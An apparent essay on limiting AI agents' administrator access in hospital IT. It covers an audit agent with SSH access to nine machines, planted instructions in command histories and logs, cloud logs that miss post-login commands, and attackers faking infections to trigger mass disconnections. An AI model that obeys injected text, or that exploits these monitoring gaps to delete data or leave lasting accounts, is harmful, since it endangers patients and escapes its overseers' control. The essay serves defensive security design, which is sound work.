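At the healthcare technology company in Maiti's paper, one agent checked the others. It could log in to all nine machines through SSH (Secure Shell), which opens a command line on a remote computer, and had permission to manage audit logging in the company's cloud. It searched startup files, command histories and configuration files for exposed keys, and checked who could read the files that held them. It also compared security settings between machines and fixed some of the problems it found.

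Maiti concedes that these privileges made the audit agent "the highest value target in the fleet". An attacker who took it over would gain a login to every machine. The agent's searches also expose it to text from all nine machines, so if someone planted an instruction in one machine's command history, the agent might follow it on the other eight. It also has to read exposed keys to report them.

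The company limited the agent's cloud account to managing the fleet, restricted access to the file containing its credentials, and recorded its actions in cloud logs that it couldn't edit. Keeping these logs is sound but may not be enough. Cloud administration logs generally record changes to cloud resources, such as creating a machine, but not the commands a program runs after logging in. Unless the company also recorded those commands, an investigator might see that the agent had changed the cloud's settings but not that it had altered a file.

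The audit received a general login to nine machines but needed much less access. An ordinary program can detect the exposed keys and loose file permissions that the audit found, and repairing them required only the right to edit a few files.

Maiti suggests two alternatives for future work: scanners that aren't agents, and separate authorisation for scanning and repair. A hospital could give the scanner read-only access to the relevant files and have it send a list of problems to a small repair program that accepts only two requests, to tighten a named file's permissions or to remove a key from it. A misled scanner could still send false reports or expose the keys it had read, so it would also need tight network limits.

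### Four arrangements short of standing administrator rights

Installing the Java fix on a live server usually requires root access, but a hospital can get an agent's help without giving it that access permanently.

The agent could work with root access on a test server that matches the live one, where it installs the update, sends sample messages through and records what breaks. If it destroys the server, engineers build another. The method fails when the test server differs from the live one. For example, an old laboratory analyser that nobody connected to the test server might stop sending results after the real update. The test server can also be dangerous, since a clone of the live system may contain real charts and working passwords. The hospital should replace both before the agent starts.

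The agent can write a proposed change to the live server, with the exact commands and instructions for undoing them, for an engineer to review and apply. This suits changes to EMR settings particularly well. If an agent set the wrong default dose in an order template, the error could reach every patient whose physician used the template, so a day's wait for review would usually be worthwhile.

An engineer's approval of a script, like a clinician's signature on an order, means little unless the engineer has read the script closely, and engineers are less likely to do that as urgent fixes pile up. A script that downloads a second file when it runs may also do things the engineer did not see, so the hospital should approve the script and every file it uses as one package, and have software check that nobody has altered the package since.

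When a job recurs often, an engineer can write a single-purpose command for it. For Java, the command would install one approved version, check the vendor's digital signature, restart the service and return to the old version if the service failed to start. The command runs as root, but the agent can only start it and can't supply a file name or any other option. This avoids the mistake in Hardy's story of the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

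This protection disappears if the agent can edit the command or a file that the command reads. A correct command can still do harm at the wrong time, for example by restarting a server while the emergency department is using it, so the hospital should set the hours when the command may run. Also, nobody can write a single-purpose command for a fault until it has been diagnosed.

For an unfamiliar fault, an engineer may have to grant wider rights for a few minutes. Semperis recommends such "just-in-time" access for agents as well as people. If a hospital grants an agent root access to one server for 15 minutes a week, the agent has that access about 0.15% of the time. Someone who steals its credential between jobs gets nothing useful, provided the access has expired.

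The same 15-minute limit on root access offers little protection against prompt injection, because the agent has root while it is reading the logs. If it followed instructions hidden in a log entry, it could delete a database in seconds or create a second account that remained after its access ended. An engineer should watch the session, and software should compare the server's accounts and scheduled tasks before and after it. Watching takes up the engineer's time, so the hospital gains less from the agent than proponents of elevated rights suggest.

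Waiting for an engineer does the most harm during an attack. In Ireland, the Health Service Executive declared a critical incident 3 hours and 41 minutes after attackers began encrypting its systems. An agent with a single-purpose command to disconnect infected workstations might have acted much sooner. Staff can reverse a disconnection, unlike a deletion, so this command is one of the best candidates for an elevated right that an agent can use without prior approval.

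An agent that can disconnect workstations still needs a limit on how many it can disconnect before a person has to approve more. With a limit of 20, a false alarm would be manageable, but the agent could do little against an attack on the scale of the one on Ireland's health service. With a limit of 2,000, an attacker could imitate an infection and get the agent to shut down much of the hospital. The hospital has to base the limit on how many machines each ward can lose, and exclude any that patients' treatment depends on. It should also compare the agent with security software that disconnects machines under fixed rules, which may do the job without a model.

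### Whether strict limits push staff to unapproved tools

Staff who can't do their work with approved tools may turn to unapproved ones that the hospital can't monitor. An overly strict hospital could then have less control than a more permissive one. Two disclosures in 2026 might seem to support this objection to strict limits.

WMAR-2 News reports that on 21 September an employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet of patient information to a public AI tool the hospital had not approved, and that the hospital notified about 3,182 patients. The spreadsheet may have included their names, record numbers, treatment dates and medications. The employee deleted the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and the hospital asked the company that runs it to delete the data.

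The reported facts don't show that restriction caused the upload, and the hospital gave no motive for it. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* reports that the hospital's response included further education about approved tools, so Bayview did have some. The employee may have found those tools inadequate, which would support the objection. But the employee may instead not have known about them, or may simply have been used to the public tool, and neither explanation would support it.

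An incident at Loma Linda University Health in California offers even less support. On 25 May, someone uploaded a file with record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic information to an outside AI platform during a research study that the health system's ethics board had approved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the upload was inadvertent, which would mean the person wasn't trying to get around a rule.

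The objection may still be right about other hospitals, since these are only two incidents and most unapproved use probably never becomes public. A hospital could check by using its network records to count attempts to reach public AI tools before and after it tightened a restriction, and by asking staff what they were trying to do.

Even a clear link would support providing better approved tools, not giving models administrator accounts. An employee with a spreadsheet to analyse needs a tool that can open it safely. NewsBreak's *OSF HealthCare is reskilling 24,000 employees to quell job-related AI fears* reports that OSF, a 16-hospital system, uses a standard process to review requests for AI tools, partly to prevent unapproved use. The article gives no figures on whether unapproved use has fallen.

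The objection is more serious when the employee is an administrator. An engineer who has no approved assistant might install one on a work computer, where it could use the engineer's keys to log in to servers. Healthcare respondents to the Semperis survey estimated that about a third of their workforce had AI installed on machines where it could access SSH and encryption keys. The estimate is rough and doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones. But a hospital that refuses to give a model an administrator's account may still have one running with an administrator's keys. To prevent this, the hospital has to control which programs run on administrators' computers. It can also give engineers an approved assistant on a test server so that they have less reason to install their own.
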